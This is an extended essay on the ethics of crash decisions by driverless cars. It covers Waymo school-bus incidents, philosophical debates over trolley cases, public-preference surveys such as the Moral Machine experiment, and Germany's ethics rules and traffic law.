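Stopping is usually the safest response when a driverless car's software can't interpret a situation. But when many cars stop together, they can delay an ambulance, which protects people near the cars but endangers a patient elsewhere. In August 2023, the San Francisco Fire Department said that two stopped Cruise cars had delayed an ambulance carrying a patient who later died. Cruise denied this and said the ambulance had room to get past. In such cases, the cars' software has no information about the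 patient, so it doesn't compare the patient's life with anyone else's.

School buses have caused a longer-lasting problem. American drivers generally have to stop when a school bus puts out its stop arms and flashes its red lights. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a case in Austin on January 12, 2026. According to Land Line, the Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a question to a remote assistant in Michigan: "Is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered no, and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

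Allen, Wallach and Smit had asked whether a machine should hand over to a human when its options might hurt someone. This car similarly consulted a human, with plenty of time to do so, but the human gave the wrong answer, though nobody was hurt. That mistake does not explain all the other cases. School Transportation News reports in *Investigation into Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continues Following Latest Collision with Student* that Waymo's cars kept passing buses in Austin despite several attempts to correct the problem.

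Waymo recalled the software in December 2025. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that NHTSA is now examining whether the recall worked in 2,895 vehicles. Most of the reported incidents happened after November 17, 2025, the date by which Waymo said it had installed the correction everywhere. Waymo's recall filing mentioned no collisions.

These failures give some support to the claim in *Why Machine Ethics?* that engineers can't always predict how complicated software will behave in a new situation, but much less to the claim about complicated networks. Neither the power cut nor the school buses forced a car to choose which of two groups of people to hit. A human driver can also pass a school bus illegally, but that mistake affects one car, while a fault in shared software can affect thousands. A successful correction also reaches all of them.

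A shared fault creates a difficult choice for the company. If Waymo took all its cars off the road until it had fixed the school-bus problem, and average human drivers covered the same miles, about three more vehicles would be in injury crashes per million miles, by Waymo's own figures. If Waymo kept the cars running, children getting on and off buses would bear the risk. The two options endanger different people, so this is a trolley-style dilemma, but managers and regulators have days or weeks to consider it. They also have other options, such as keeping the cars away from school-bus routes in the morning and afternoon until the fix works.

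## Whether verdicts on trolley cases can guide the design of vehicles

Crash records alone cannot show whether trolley cases are useful to designers, because people use the cases for different purposes. Some people use them to forecast situations that vehicles will sooner or later face, and others to specify what a vehicle should do in those situations. Philosophers mostly use them to isolate a principle, by changing one feature, such as whether someone kills or lets die, and seeing whether the verdict changes. Allen, Wallach and Smit made a forecast about rail networks and then asked for a specification, and critics have mostly attacked those two uses.

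### From a verdict to a program

Trolley Optimists, as Basl and Behrends call them, would program vehicles to follow the verdict on a trolley case in similar accidents. For example, a group of people runs into the street, and the car can miss them only by turning onto the sidewalk, where it will kill one pedestrian. This resembles the choice at the switch. For the footbridge, Basl and Behrends imagine an empty, out-of-control car that will hit five pedestrians unless another driverless car, with a passenger inside, drives into it. If pushing the man off the bridge is wrong, the occupied car should apparently stay out of the way.

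This reasoning works only if the trolley case and the accident are alike in every respect that affects the verdict. The philosophers Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids argued in 2016 that they are not. Nyholm (2018), in *The ethics of crashes with self-driving cars*, restates their contrasts:

- **The decision.** A trolley case reduces the decision to a few factors, while designers face the real one with all its complications. They are also a large group planning ahead, whereas the trolley driver is alone and must act at once.
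- **Responsibility.** A trolley case asks us to ignore moral and legal responsibility, which is central to real traffic accidents.
- **Certainty.** The trolley driver knows what each choice will lead to. Designers don't know which situations their cars will meet, so they have to estimate risks.

Nyholm (2023), in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, reports that Kamm and the philosopher Antti Kauppinen both point out that responsibility also affects who should bear the danger. The people on the trolley tracks are equally innocent, but in traffic one person's recklessness may have created the danger, and it can seem fair for that person to bear more of the risk.

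Basl and Behrends reply that philosophers can add the missing factors, for example by describing a switch that works 80 percent of the time or specifying the legal penalty for each choice. Trolley cases can also describe decisions made in advance. In 1996 Kamm imagined a self-driving ambulance whose designers had to decide whether it should always hurry dying patients to the hospital, even if it would hit pedestrians on the way.

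Adding factors one at a time is a good way to isolate a principle, but it does not produce a usable specification. Ten factors that can each be present or absent make 1,024 cases, and people's verdicts probably become less firm as the cases get more complicated.

### Whether the cases have to happen

Keeling defends trolley cases against four objections: that they will not happen on real roads, that they differ morally from real collisions, that cars cannot deliberate about them, and that they address the wrong question.

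The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich gives a careful version of the claim that such dilemmas will not happen. He argues that a car slow enough to make a meaningful choice is unlikely to face a dilemma, while a car fast enough to face one probably lacks the control to choose. The distances calculated earlier suggest that he is nearly right about towns but overstates the lack of control at higher speeds. At 80 km/h, a car with quick reactions could steer around a person but not stop in time over a range of more than 14 meters, though this would be a dilemma only if someone else were in the way of the swerve.

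Keeling argues that trolley cases would be relevant even if cars never faced them. He compares them to the ideal gas law, which relates a gas's pressure and volume to its amount and temperature. No gas is ideal, since real particles take up space, but the law still describes many real gases well. Similarly, a trolley case may show how one property of an act affects whether it is permissible.

Keeling uses this method against Julian De Freitas and two colleagues, who wrote that the main safety goal for any driver is to avoid harm. In his example, a motorcyclist is skidding toward a crowd on the pavement. If a driverless car brakes, the motorcyclist will hit and kill the crowd. If it accelerates into the motorcyclist, it will kill him but save everyone else. Keeling thinks the car is morally permitted to brake, so avoiding harm can't be all that matters. But De Freitas and colleagues called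 it the *main* goal, so they could agree with him about the motorcyclist.

Keeling is right that unrealistic cases can be useful, because one clear counterexample refutes a general principle even if it never happens. He is less convincing when he uses the cases to find principles that cars should follow. Physicists can measure how far a real gas departs from the ideal gas law, but there is no similar way to tell how far a moral principle will hold outside the cases that suggested it. For example, the principle that killing one person is worse than letting five die seems right when a surgeon needs organs, but Thomson originally thought that a bystander could permissibly switch a trolley away from five people and onto one.

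Keeling says that if Foot explained these cases correctly, cars should be designed to take account of the difference between killing and letting die. This would change little in most collisions, since on Foot's account a car kills whether it holds its course or swerves. The difference matters mainly when the danger comes from something other than the car, such as the skidding motorcycle.

### Certainty and risk

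A simple version of the moral objection is that trolley cases leave out things that matter in real collisions, such as who caused the danger and what a carmaker owes its passengers. Keeling replies that one factor doesn't become irrelevant just because others matter too, but he accepts that trolley cases can't fully settle how vehicles should be designed.

Nyholm and Smids make a stronger objection, that reasoning about risk is "categorically different" from reasoning about known outcomes. Keeling answers with the standard model of decisions under risk. The car does not know which of several possible worlds it is in. In one world the pedestrian steps into the road, and in another she stays where she is. The car assigns each world *ω*ᵢ a credence *cr*(*ω*ᵢ), which is a degree of belief from 0 to 1. Each action leads to an outcome *x*ᵢ in each world, and the outcome has a utility *u*(*x*ᵢ),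 a number for its moral value. The best-known rule chooses the action with the highest expected utility:

Σ *cr*(*ω*ᵢ) × *u*(*x*ᵢ)

Keeling argues that designers must assign utilities to outcomes before they can calculate anything, and that trolley cases help them do this. For example, suppose, using invented numbers, that braking leaves a 10 percent chance of killing a pedestrian in the car's lane, while swerving creates a 3 percent chance of killing a cyclist outside it. If each death has a utility of −100, braking scores −10 and swerving −3, so the car should swerve. But if killing someone by moving the danger onto them is four times as bad, swerving scores −12 and the car should brake.

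A trolley verdict can set an upper limit on that multiplier. If it is permissible to turn the trolley away from five people and onto one, the multiplier in this model can't be more than five. The verdict doesn't determine whether it should be four or two, and that choice would change what the car does.

The model also shows where Keeling's reply falls short. He says the question of what the utilities should depend on is the same with and without risk. But one action might be certain to kill a particular person, while another is certain to kill exactly one of a hundred people, each with an equal chance of dying. One person dies in every possible world, so the two actions look the same in a trolley case, which describes only one world. Goodall's proposal to value a life more highly as death becomes likelier would make the first action worse. Designers who agree with him have to consider how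 likely each death was, and they can't learn how much that matters from cases in which every death is certain.

### Rules for cars and rules for engineers

Keeling concedes more to the objection that cars cannot deliberate about trolley cases. Himmelreich argues that these cases suit software with explicit rules, whereas engineers increasingly use neural networks that learn their behavior. Keeling considers this objection decisive against "collision optimisation algorithms", which take a description of a crash and return the permitted actions. The philosopher Derek Leben proposed one such algorithm, which applies the maximin rule to people's chances of survival. Keeling also points out that even the number of people involved may be unknown.

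That lack of knowledge is still a problem, but Keeling probably conceded too much about explicit rules. Three years later, Geisslinger and colleagues' planner applied explicit weights to its principles, at least in simulation.

Keeling proposes using trolley cases to inform the engineers instead of the car. He distinguishes a decision procedure, which is a method of deliberating, from a criterion of rightness, which explains why an action is right. A utilitarian may believe that only total well-being matters, yet advise people to act out of gratitude or kindness because this produces more well-being than calculating does. Similarly, a moral principle could guide engineers without any car having to apply it.

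His example is Kamm's Principle of Permissible Harm. Roughly, it allows a death caused by the same event that saves a larger number of people, as when the trolley turns, but not a death that is merely a means of saving them, as on the footbridge. It clearly applies in at least one case. If a company could send one driverless car to block another, the principle would forbid using a car with a passenger inside, and engineers could write this as a fixed rule. But the principle doesn't help them decide how much room to leave a cyclist, which is a much more common decision.

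### Whether the choice is a moral one

Himmelreich also argues that people disagree about moral principles, so society needs a compromise instead of a philosopher's verdict. Keeling agrees that any solution needs broad acceptance but denies that acceptance is enough, because there would be a moral reason to reject an immoral rule even if the public chose it. He adds that laws against theft and murder rest partly on moral arguments, and most people accept them.

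Those laws are an easy case because hardly anyone defends murder, whereas Thomson came to reject her own verdict on the bystander. Keeling shows that moral arguments belong in the public debate, but he doesn't show that they can settle it. His disagreement with Himmelreich may be smaller than it looks. According to Nyholm's 2023 chapter, Himmelreich wanted something like John Rawls's overlapping consensus, in which people with different moral views support the same arrangement, rather than a formula for adding up preferences. Moral arguments could help people reach such a consensus.

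### Training for rare emergencies

Basl and Behrends think the usual objections to Trolley Optimism miss its main problem, which comes from how driverless cars learn. They imagine two programmers who both want to save as many lives as possible. One wants to train the car on ordinary driving, because unavoidable crashes are very rare. The other wants to include many such crashes so that the car makes the right choice in them. The first replies that this could make the car worse at ordinary driving and so cause more crashes.

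Suppose that over a billion miles, cars trained only on ordinary driving face 10 unavoidable choices between hitting five people and hitting one. They hit the five in half of these cases, killing 30 people in total. Cars trained on many crashes always hit the one person, but they drive slightly worse the rest of the time, so they face 40 such choices and kill 40 people. A designer who wants to save the most lives should choose the cars that sometimes hit the five, even though hitting the five is the wrong choice in each emergency.

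So even a correct verdict on a trolley case may be a bad specification. The principle behind the verdict still applies, but to the whole design. How often a correct verdict makes a bad specification depends on how much emergency training harms ordinary driving, which Basl and Behrends do not measure. The conflict could be smaller if separate software, such as Mbrice and colleagues' Ethical Decision Head (2026), takes over when a crash is unavoidable. Engineers could train that software without changing how the car normally drives, though it might take over when it shouldn't.

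### Decisions before the emergency

Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, argues that trolley cases distract people from more important design choices. She expects driverless cars to use a mathematical model called a partially observed Markov decision process. The car can't observe everything around it, so it keeps a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible state of the road. A policy tells it what to do for each belief. After each action, the car gets new sensor data and updates the belief. The best policy maximizes the expected sum of present and future rewards:

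*r*₀ + *γr*₁ + *γ*²*r*₂ + …

Here *r*₀ is the reward at the first step, *r*₁ the reward at the next, and so on. The number *γ*, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

A trolley case covers only one decision, often after all the better options have gone. In the earlier example, a person appeared 12 meters in front of a car doing 50 km/h, and the car hit them at 24 km/h despite braking hard. At 40 km/h, it would have stopped in about 10 meters, before reaching them. Driving the previous 200 meters at 40 km/h would have taken only 3.6 seconds longer. Whether the car slows down depends on how its designers reward it for saving time and avoiding danger, and Roff wants people to examine this kind of design choice. She also asks who will benefit from driverless cars. Delivery by driverless car may help wealthy neighborhoods but do little for poor areas without grocery stores.

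Roff adds that the mathematics can't supply the right answer to a dilemma. The software learns from rewards, so designers must decide in advance which results to reward. Learning may also take many mistakes. One research team let a drone crash more than 11,500 times to teach it to navigate.

The philosopher Patrick Lin defended trolley cases as an "intuition pump" for testing whether numbers matter and whether killing is worse than letting die. Roff replies that they are unnecessary whichever moral theory designers accept, because utilitarians will save the larger group and people who think killing is always forbidden will reject both options. This leaves out Foot and Thomson, who rejected utilitarianism but still thought the driver should turn the trolley. Anyone with views like theirs needs to work out when moving a danger onto someone else is permissible. Designers must also answer this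 to decide how heavily to penalize a swerve toward someone who was safe. Trolley cases could therefore help with the reward function, which Roff considers more important.

### Dilemmas as tests

Researchers also use dilemmas to test whether software behaves ethically. LaCroix (2022), in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, calls this a category mistake. A benchmark consists of a dataset and a measure of performance. In image recognition, the dataset includes a label for what each picture shows, so a program's score measures how often it is right. If the dataset consists of survey answers about dilemmas, the score measures how closely the program agrees with the people surveyed. If those people are wrong, a program could get a perfect score by making the same mistakes.

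LaCroix considers the reply that there are no moral facts, so public approval is the best available standard. He accepts that survey data would then be the right tool, but objects that researchers often present a sociological result as a moral one. He also worries that companies could call a car ethical because it scores well on an industry-standard set of trolley cases.

LaCroix goes too far in saying that moral dilemmas have no right answer by design. Foot's contrast between the driver and the judge helped her because she was confident in both verdicts. His claim that nobody has established the correct moral theory is more defensible, and he accepts that dilemmas could be used to check software if one were established.

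Dilemmas can also be used, less ambitiously, to test how well a program follows a written rule. Mbrice and colleagues did this by comparing their program's choices with such a rule. The test is useful to engineers who have already chosen the rule, but it is not evidence that they chose well.

### Extending the rules for human drivers

Traffic law could provide the standard instead. J. Christian Gerdes, an engineer at Stanford, worked on this idea with colleagues at Ford. According to Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars*, they started from Ford's policy of always following the law and asked when, if ever, a driverless car could ethically break traffic laws. D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues (2022), in *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles*, treat driving as a social contract that has developed through legislation and court decisions. They propose three rules,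 in order of priority:

1. Maintain the duty of care, which is the legal duty to take reasonable care not to hurt others, toward all road users.
2. Actively avoid harm.
3. Follow the traffic code.

A car may therefore cross a lane marking to avoid a cyclist if the next lane is clear, because avoiding harm has priority over the traffic code. If a pedestrian suddenly steps out, the car should brake rather than swerve into oncoming traffic, because swerving would breach its duty of care to the oncoming drivers. If the car was driving carefully beforehand, it has not breached its duty to the pedestrian.

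D'Amato and colleagues already answer a trolley question by putting the duty of care above avoiding harm, although they say their approach avoids "endless philosophical debate". Under that ranking, the car should apparently stay in its lane even if five pedestrians are ahead and there is only one oncoming driver. Hübner and White (2018), in *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars*, use the early papers by Foot and Thomson to support similar limits and to distinguish people already involved in a dangerous situation from people who are not. Lawlor thinks the trolley problem for cars could be to explain why a car should not swerve even if we should divert the trolley in an apparently similar case. He compares trolley cases to laboratory experiments.

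The social contract also leaves engineers with a lot to decide. The American model traffic code requires a "reasonable and prudent" following distance, and engineers have to turn this into a number of meters. The duty of care is even less help when a car has made a mistake and must hit one of two people, because the car owes that duty to both.

### Recent defenses and replies

In his 2023 chapter, Nyholm views trolley cases more favorably than he and Smids did in 2016. He argues that comparing them with cars is bound to be useful. The comparison helps directly if the cases reveal a principle that applies to cars. Even if they don't, explaining why helps indirectly by showing people what matters in real crashes. He recommends combining trolley cases with other methods and thinks philosophers who dislike the cases can leave them to others.

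The indirect benefit is real, since the contrasts with Smids came from such a comparison. But it is a very weak defense, because almost any bad analogy could be useful in this way. It doesn't show that trolley cases deserve as much attention as they have received.

In their 2025 book *Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair use the cases more directly. They conclude that a car may turn away from a larger group toward a smaller one. But they think it would be wrong to send a small driverless car with a passenger into the path of an empty one to save five pedestrians. They admit that no explanation of this difference has convinced many philosophers.

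Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, replies that we should either find a widely acceptable explanation or stop treating redirection as an option. He points out that Thomson herself gave it up, and he argues that braking should be the default. He also accuses Paulo and Kirchmair of overestimating the technology by assuming that cars will drive themselves everywhere, when a car that works in one environment may fail in another.

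Braking is a good default for the practical reasons Davnall gives, but the lack of an agreed explanation for the verdicts on trolley cases is not a good argument for it. People can be justified in a moral judgment before anyone has explained it. Thomson's change of mind does not help Hölzer much either, because it concerned only the bystander, and a driverless car is in the driver's position.

### Controllers choosing a track

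Critics have mostly had cars in mind. The table shows which use of trolley cases each objection counts against, and whether the objection also applies to a human or automatic railway controller choosing a track for a runaway train.

| Objection | Use it counts against | Railway controller |
|---|---|---|
| The cases will not happen | Forecast | Weak: they are rare, but Commerce came close |
| Real outcomes are uncertain | Specification, and some principles about risk | Applies |
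| Real people share responsibility unequally | Specification | Applies, for example to trespassers |
| The software can't follow explicit rules | Specification | Mostly fails |
| Training for emergencies harms normal operation | Specification | Mostly fails |
| Society should choose, not philosophers | Specification | Applies |
| A dilemma has no agreed answer to test against | Specification, when used as a test | Applies |
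| Earlier decisions matter more | Attention to any of the three | Applies |

A runaway train resembles the original trolley case more closely than a car does, because it can reach only a few tracks and cannot brake. The usual advice to stay in lane and brake therefore does not help the controller. Interlocking runs on fixed rules, so a railway could add a rule for runaways without retraining anything, although engineers would have to check that it did not interfere with normal routing.

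Uncertainty is a more serious obstacle. The dispatchers at Commerce were badly wrong about where the commuter train was, so a rule to send the runaway toward fewer people would have relied on wrong information.

The distinction between killing and letting die could matter more on a railway than on the road. By diverting the runaway, the Commerce dispatchers endangered the people beside House Track No. 4. If they had left it on the main line and it had hit the commuter train, they might have said that they had only failed to save the passengers. But Union Pacific's own crews had let the cars loose, so the company probably could not use a bystander's excuse. Thomson's case of the careless surgeon suggests that the company's earlier fault does not settle what its dispatchers may do afterward. Someone writing a rule for runaways would need to decide whether the railway is in the driver's position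 or the bystander's. If it is in the driver's, Foot's view implies that the railway should choose the track where it will do the least harm.

The philosopher Allen Wood, whom Nyholm discusses, thinks that the real moral question in many trolley cases is how anyone allowed the situation to arise. At Commerce, lax use of handbrakes allowed it. Correcting that practice was more valuable than any rule for choosing between tracks, but it could not help the chief dispatcher once the cars were on the main line.

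## What the public prefers and what the law permits

At Commerce, the chief dispatcher had no rule for choosing a track, but he had some time to think. A driverless car has almost none, so people, mostly the company's engineers, have to set its priorities beforehand. Lawmakers can forbid some designs, regulators can refuse to approve others, and customers can decline to buy the car. Psychologists have spent a decade asking people what they want. The public's answers conflict with the law most clearly over whether a car should save a child before an adult.

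### Cars that people approve of but would not buy

In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff (2016) asked Americans about cars that would sacrifice their own passengers to save a larger number of pedestrians. MIT News reported that they ran six surveys between June and November 2015 on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The first asked 182 participants about a car that must kill either one passenger or ten pedestrians. In the paper's 2015 version, 76 percent thought it more moral to sacrifice the passenger, with a margin of error of about 6 or 7 points.

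Participants also rated their willingness to buy a car, imagining themselves in it with a family member. Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, give the results on a scale from 1 to 100. Willingness to buy was 50 for a car that protected its passengers and 19 for one that would sacrifice them. Participants still wanted other people to buy the second kind. Such cars make people safer as pedestrians but less safe as passengers.

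A law could remove this temptation by requiring every car to minimize deaths. But participants disapproved of such a law and said it would make them less willing to buy a driverless car. Bonnefon and his colleagues warned that the law could lead to more deaths. Suppose, with invented numbers, that driverless cars would save 1,000 lives a year and the self-sacrificing rule would save another ten. If the law delayed the cars by one year, the rule would take a century to make up for the 1,000 lives lost.

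That argument holds only if people do what they told the researchers they would do and know how a car would behave. Robotaxi passengers pay for a ride, not a car, and the companies publish little about how their software weighs risk. The interests of passengers and pedestrians still conflict, but customers may not notice.

People's answers also depend on which role they imagine themselves in. In the first experiment of *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas* (Mayer, Bell and Buchner, 2021), 325 people, mostly young women recruited around a German university, imagined being the passenger, a pedestrian or an observer. The car would hit either an obstacle, killing its one passenger, or one, two, five or ten pedestrians. People who imagined being the passenger were the least willing to sacrifice the passenger, and those who imagined being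 a pedestrian were the most willing. All three groups became more willing as the number of pedestrians rose, and across the experiments most people in every role would give up one life, even their own, to save several others. A later experiment used indirect questions to check whether people were only trying to look good, and found no sign of it.

### Forty million decisions

Three of the researchers behind the 2016 surveys then helped build a much larger one. For *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) put dilemmas on a website in June 2016 and collected 39.61 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories. Each dilemma showed a driverless car whose brakes had suddenly failed. The car could stay on course and kill one group or swerve and kill another, and visitors clicked on the outcome they preferred.

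The dilemmas varied nine things:

- whether the victims were people or pets
- how many there were
- their age
- their sex
- their physical fitness
- their social status
- whether they were passengers or pedestrians
- whether the pedestrians were crossing legally
- whether saving them required the car to swerve

Because the website varied these factors together, the researchers could estimate the effect of each one averaged over the rest. They measured each effect as a difference in the probability of being spared. For age, the difference was 0.49. Since one group always survives, visitors spared the young about 75 percent of the time and the old about 25 percent.

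Visitors most strongly preferred saving people over pets, more lives over fewer and the young over the old. They had a moderate preference for saving people who were crossing legally. They also favored women, fit people and people of high status, but hardly cared whether the victims were pedestrians or passengers, or whether the car swerved. Nearly half a million visitors answered questions about their own age, sex, education, income, politics and religion. None of these traits reversed any of the nine preferences.

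Preferences differed more between countries. Awad and colleagues grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 participants into three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe, the Eastern one includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern one consists of Latin America, France and places with French influence. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one, which also favored women and fit people more strongly. Participants from individualistic cultures had a stronger preference for saving the larger number. Those from poorer countries with weaker legal institutions were more forgiving of people who crossed illegally, and those from countries with greater economic inequality treated rich and poor less equally.

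A company that wanted to follow these preferences would have to decide whose to follow. Savulescu and colleagues note that people in Eastern countries had a stronger preference for sparing law-abiding pedestrians than for sparing the young. The same car might therefore need different priorities in France and Japan, and perhaps have to change them when a visitor drove it across a border.

Awad and colleagues list two important limits. The participants chose to visit the website, so they do not represent any country's population and probably include too many people who like technology. The scenarios also assumed that the car knew exactly who everyone was and who would die. Another limit is that the Moral Machine's car has failed brakes, which make it more like a runaway train.

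### Choosing not to choose by age or status

Critics also objected that visitors had to pick one victim or the other. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argued that this method made people appear to want unequal treatment. When they let participants choose to treat both potential victims equally, most did. Even for age, where the Moral Machine had found a strong preference, 77 percent chose equality in one study and 61 percent in another.

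Visitors to the Moral Machine could avoid showing a preference for the young by always keeping the car on course, because the website randomly chose which group was in the car's path. But few would have worked this out, and nothing on the screen described staying on course as the impartial choice.

An instruction to treat people equally is too vague for a car to follow. If a car must hit either a man or a woman, equal treatment could mean choosing at random, alternating between crashes, or staying on course whoever is there. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025) tested these three versions in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*. They call all three impartial because none uses the victims' personal characteristics. Each of the 102 participants answered nine questions, which combined the three versions with three pairs of victims: a man and a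 woman, a doctor and a homeless person, and a child and an elderly person.

| Question | Share choosing the impartial option |
|---|---|
| All nine | 68% |
| Impartial option was to stay on course | 76% |
| Impartial option was to choose at random | 67% |
| Impartial option was to take turns | 61% |
| Man or woman | 90% |
| Doctor or homeless person | 74% |
| Child or elderly person | 41% |

This is the closest to a recent replication, and it supports the critics on sex and status but not on age. Of the answers about the child and the elderly person, 59 percent favored saving the child, even though an impartial option was available. Paulo and colleagues think the difference from the 2020 result may come from the wording, since "treat them equally" sounds better than a rule under which the child might die. If so, the less attractive wording is more useful, because a real car would have to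 follow some such rule. But the sample is small, and the percentages could easily differ by several points in a larger one.

### Surveys that add risk

Meder, Fleischhut and colleagues (2019), in *How Should Autonomous Cars Drive?*, ran two studies with 1,638 participants in which nobody knew for certain whether the car would hit someone. Participants knew the probabilities in some cases (risk) but not in others (uncertainty). They also judged a car's behavior after it had harmed someone. Participants preferred that the car stay in its lane by default. Davnall also recommends staying in the lane, for reasons of physics and predictability.

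de Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2021), in *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles*, varied the probabilities more systematically. Their participants, recruited on Mechanical Turk, programmed a car that would enter a tunnel and find five pedestrians in the way. It could hit them or swerve into the wall and endanger its driver, who represented the participant. In the first experiment, the driver and the pedestrians faced the same chance of serious injury, from 10 to 90 percent. As that chance rose, the 94 participants became less willing to swerve, although swerving always endangered one person instead of five.

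A second experiment with 276 people varied the driver's risk and the pedestrians' risk separately. Participants swerved more often when the driver's risk was low and when the pedestrians' risk was high. In a third experiment, 111 people could set how high the pedestrians' risk had to be before the car would swerve. These thresholds rose less than the driver's risk did and, on average, stayed below it.

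These thresholds can be compared with those of two rules for planning software. If swerving would expose the driver to a 50 percent risk, a car following maximin, which protects whoever is worst off, would swerve when each pedestrian's risk is above 50 percent. A car minimizing total risk would swerve when each pedestrian's risk is above 10 percent, because there are five pedestrians. The average participant therefore favored more protection for the pedestrians than maximin gives. But the average may not describe many people, since de Melo and colleagues assigned a threshold of 0 to anyone who would always swerve and 100 to anyone who never would.

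In the fourth experiment, 200 people heard what earlier participants had supposedly chosen. Those who heard that most people had swerved were more likely to swerve too. People who say they would never buy a self-sacrificing car might therefore change their minds if such cars became common, and those who approve of them now might stop approving after the first well-publicized death.

All of these studies describe emergencies. Krügel and Uhl (2022), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, asked about ordinary driving. They showed people in Germany a driverless car between two other road users and let them slide it left or right through 99 positions. A collision was very unlikely, but it would kill everyone involved. The middle position made a collision least likely, and moving toward one side increased the chance of hitting the road user on that side.

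When each of the other cars held one person, participants put the driverless car almost exactly in the middle. When one of those cars held more people than the other, participants moved the driverless car toward the one with fewer. According to the study's statistical model, they moved an empty driverless car about 9 positions farther when the other cars held five people and one person than when they held equal numbers. So participants were willing to accept a slightly higher chance of a crash to make the worst crash less likely. They also gave a cyclist slightly more room than a car with one person in it.

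The results were much the same when participants imagined themselves inside the driverless car. Krügel and Uhl infer that people are more altruistic about small risks than about certain death, so the conflict Bonnefon and colleagues found may be weaker in ordinary traffic. That is plausible, but Krügel and Uhl asked where the car should drive, not which car people would buy, and participants in the 2016 study also gave unselfish answers until the researchers asked about buying. The sample also has a weakness. It started out representative of Germany, but Krügel and Uhl kept only the 1,807 of 4,104 people who correctly answered two questions about how the task worked.

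### What vehicle experts would do

The people who build and regulate driverless cars have more influence over them than survey participants do. Milford, Malgir and colleagues (2025), in *All things equal*, interviewed 46 experts, including 33 who had worked directly on driverless vehicles and three regulators. The interviewers described two situations. In one, a car comes around a blind bend and must hit one of two pedestrians. In the other, a boulder falls onto the road, and the car must either hit it and kill the occupant or swerve onto the pavement and kill a pedestrian. They then changed the details to see whether the experts would change their minds.

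Thirteen experts kept their opinions in both cases and eight changed them in both. Six avoided answering, one of whom said that we should stop using the technology if it had to toss coins more than very rarely. The remaining experts changed their minds about only one case or weren't sure.

Seventeen experts cited the number of lives. Some gave a practical reason as well as a moral one, saying that steering away from a group is safer because a single person's movements are easier to predict. Ten said that obeying the traffic rules was most important, and ten cited responsibility. In the boulder case, eight would not send the car onto the pavement however many people were on board, because the occupants had chosen to travel by car and the pedestrian had not agreed to that risk. Five cared whether the potential victims were good people. Three would always protect the occupants, and one of these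 had heard from several companies that protecting occupants was their priority.

These numbers do not show how common each view is in the industry, because the researchers recruited some participants through others and did not ask everyone the same follow-up questions. But the interviews show that leaving the choice to engineers would not produce one agreed answer. Two people working on the same software could disagree, with one willing to swerve to save the larger group and the other believing that a car must never mount the pavement.

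### How much public opinion should count

The philosopher John Harris called the Moral Machine "useless" as a guide to policy, arguing that the public has no right to decide by preference who will die. Savulescu and colleagues agree that policy should disregard some preferences. Even if a large majority wanted cars to save members of their own ethnic group, regulators should not act on that preference.

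Savulescu and colleagues do not think regulators can rely on moral theory alone, because the theories disagree. In the trolley case, a utilitarian saves the five, some other philosophers would not turn the trolley, and a strict egalitarian might toss a coin to give all six people an equal chance of surviving. Philosophers also base their theories partly on their own intuitions about such cases, and it is not obvious why only theirs should count. Savulescu and colleagues therefore propose using surveys as one input and checking each preference against moral principles and for signs of prejudice. Public opinion would count for more where reasonable people disagree.

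That procedure is sensible, but it doesn't settle the question about age. A preference for saving children might come from prejudice against the old or from the fact that a child who dies loses more years of life. Savulescu and colleagues also reject letting owners choose their cars' priorities, because most would choose to protect themselves. De Melo and colleagues would give owners some control within legal limits, so that more people buy the cars.

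### What German law says

Germany was the first country to adopt official guidelines on these choices. In 2017, an ethics commission appointed by the transport ministry published 20 rules. Rule 7, which puts human life above animals and property, agrees with the Moral Machine's results, but Rule 9 contradicts them by forbidding any distinction by personal features such as age or sex. Awad and colleagues warned that a government that gives children no special status will have to explain why, and should expect a strong backlash when a driverless car kills children.

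It is harder to tell whether the commission would let a car sacrifice a few people to save many. In Rule 9, the commission forbids setting victims off against one another but adds that general programming to reduce the number of people injured may be justifiable. Awad and colleagues and Mayer and colleagues therefore think it left the question open. Milford and colleagues instead think Rule 2 rejects such sacrifices, because it puts the protection of people above "all other utilitarian considerations". The first reading is better because Rule 2 mainly makes doing less harm than human drivers a condition for allowing automated cars at all, while Rule 9 deals directly with unavoidable accidents.

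The background to the commission's caution is a 2006 ruling in which Germany's Federal Constitutional Court struck down a law that would have let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner. The court held that the state may not kill innocent passengers to save people on the ground, because that would treat the passengers as mere objects. The commission thought a program written in advance might be different, as long as it reduced the risk to every road user equally. Nobody would yet know who the victims would be, so the program would be in everyone's interest.

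Suppose a car will kill either five people or one, and you are equally likely to be any of the six. If the car always hits the larger group, your chance of dying is 5/6. If it always hits the single person, your chance is 1/6, so you should prefer the second rule. But people do not take these positions equally often. Someone who usually walks alone will be the single person more often than someone who walks a class of children to school. A rule that favors groups may therefore lower the total number of deaths but raise the risk to people who walk alone, in which case it fails the commission's condition.

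Rule 9 also says that "parties involved in the generation of mobility risks must not sacrifice non-involved parties". In the boulder case, the car therefore may not save its occupant by driving onto the pavement. Eight of the experts Milford and colleagues interviewed reached the same conclusion.

The commission's rules were only advice, but parliament put part of them into law in 2021. Section 1e of the road traffic act requires a car with an autonomous driving function to have an accident-avoidance system designed to prevent and reduce harm. If harm is unavoidable, the system must consider the importance of what is at stake and give human life the highest priority. If every option endangers someone's life, it may not weigh those lives by personal characteristics.

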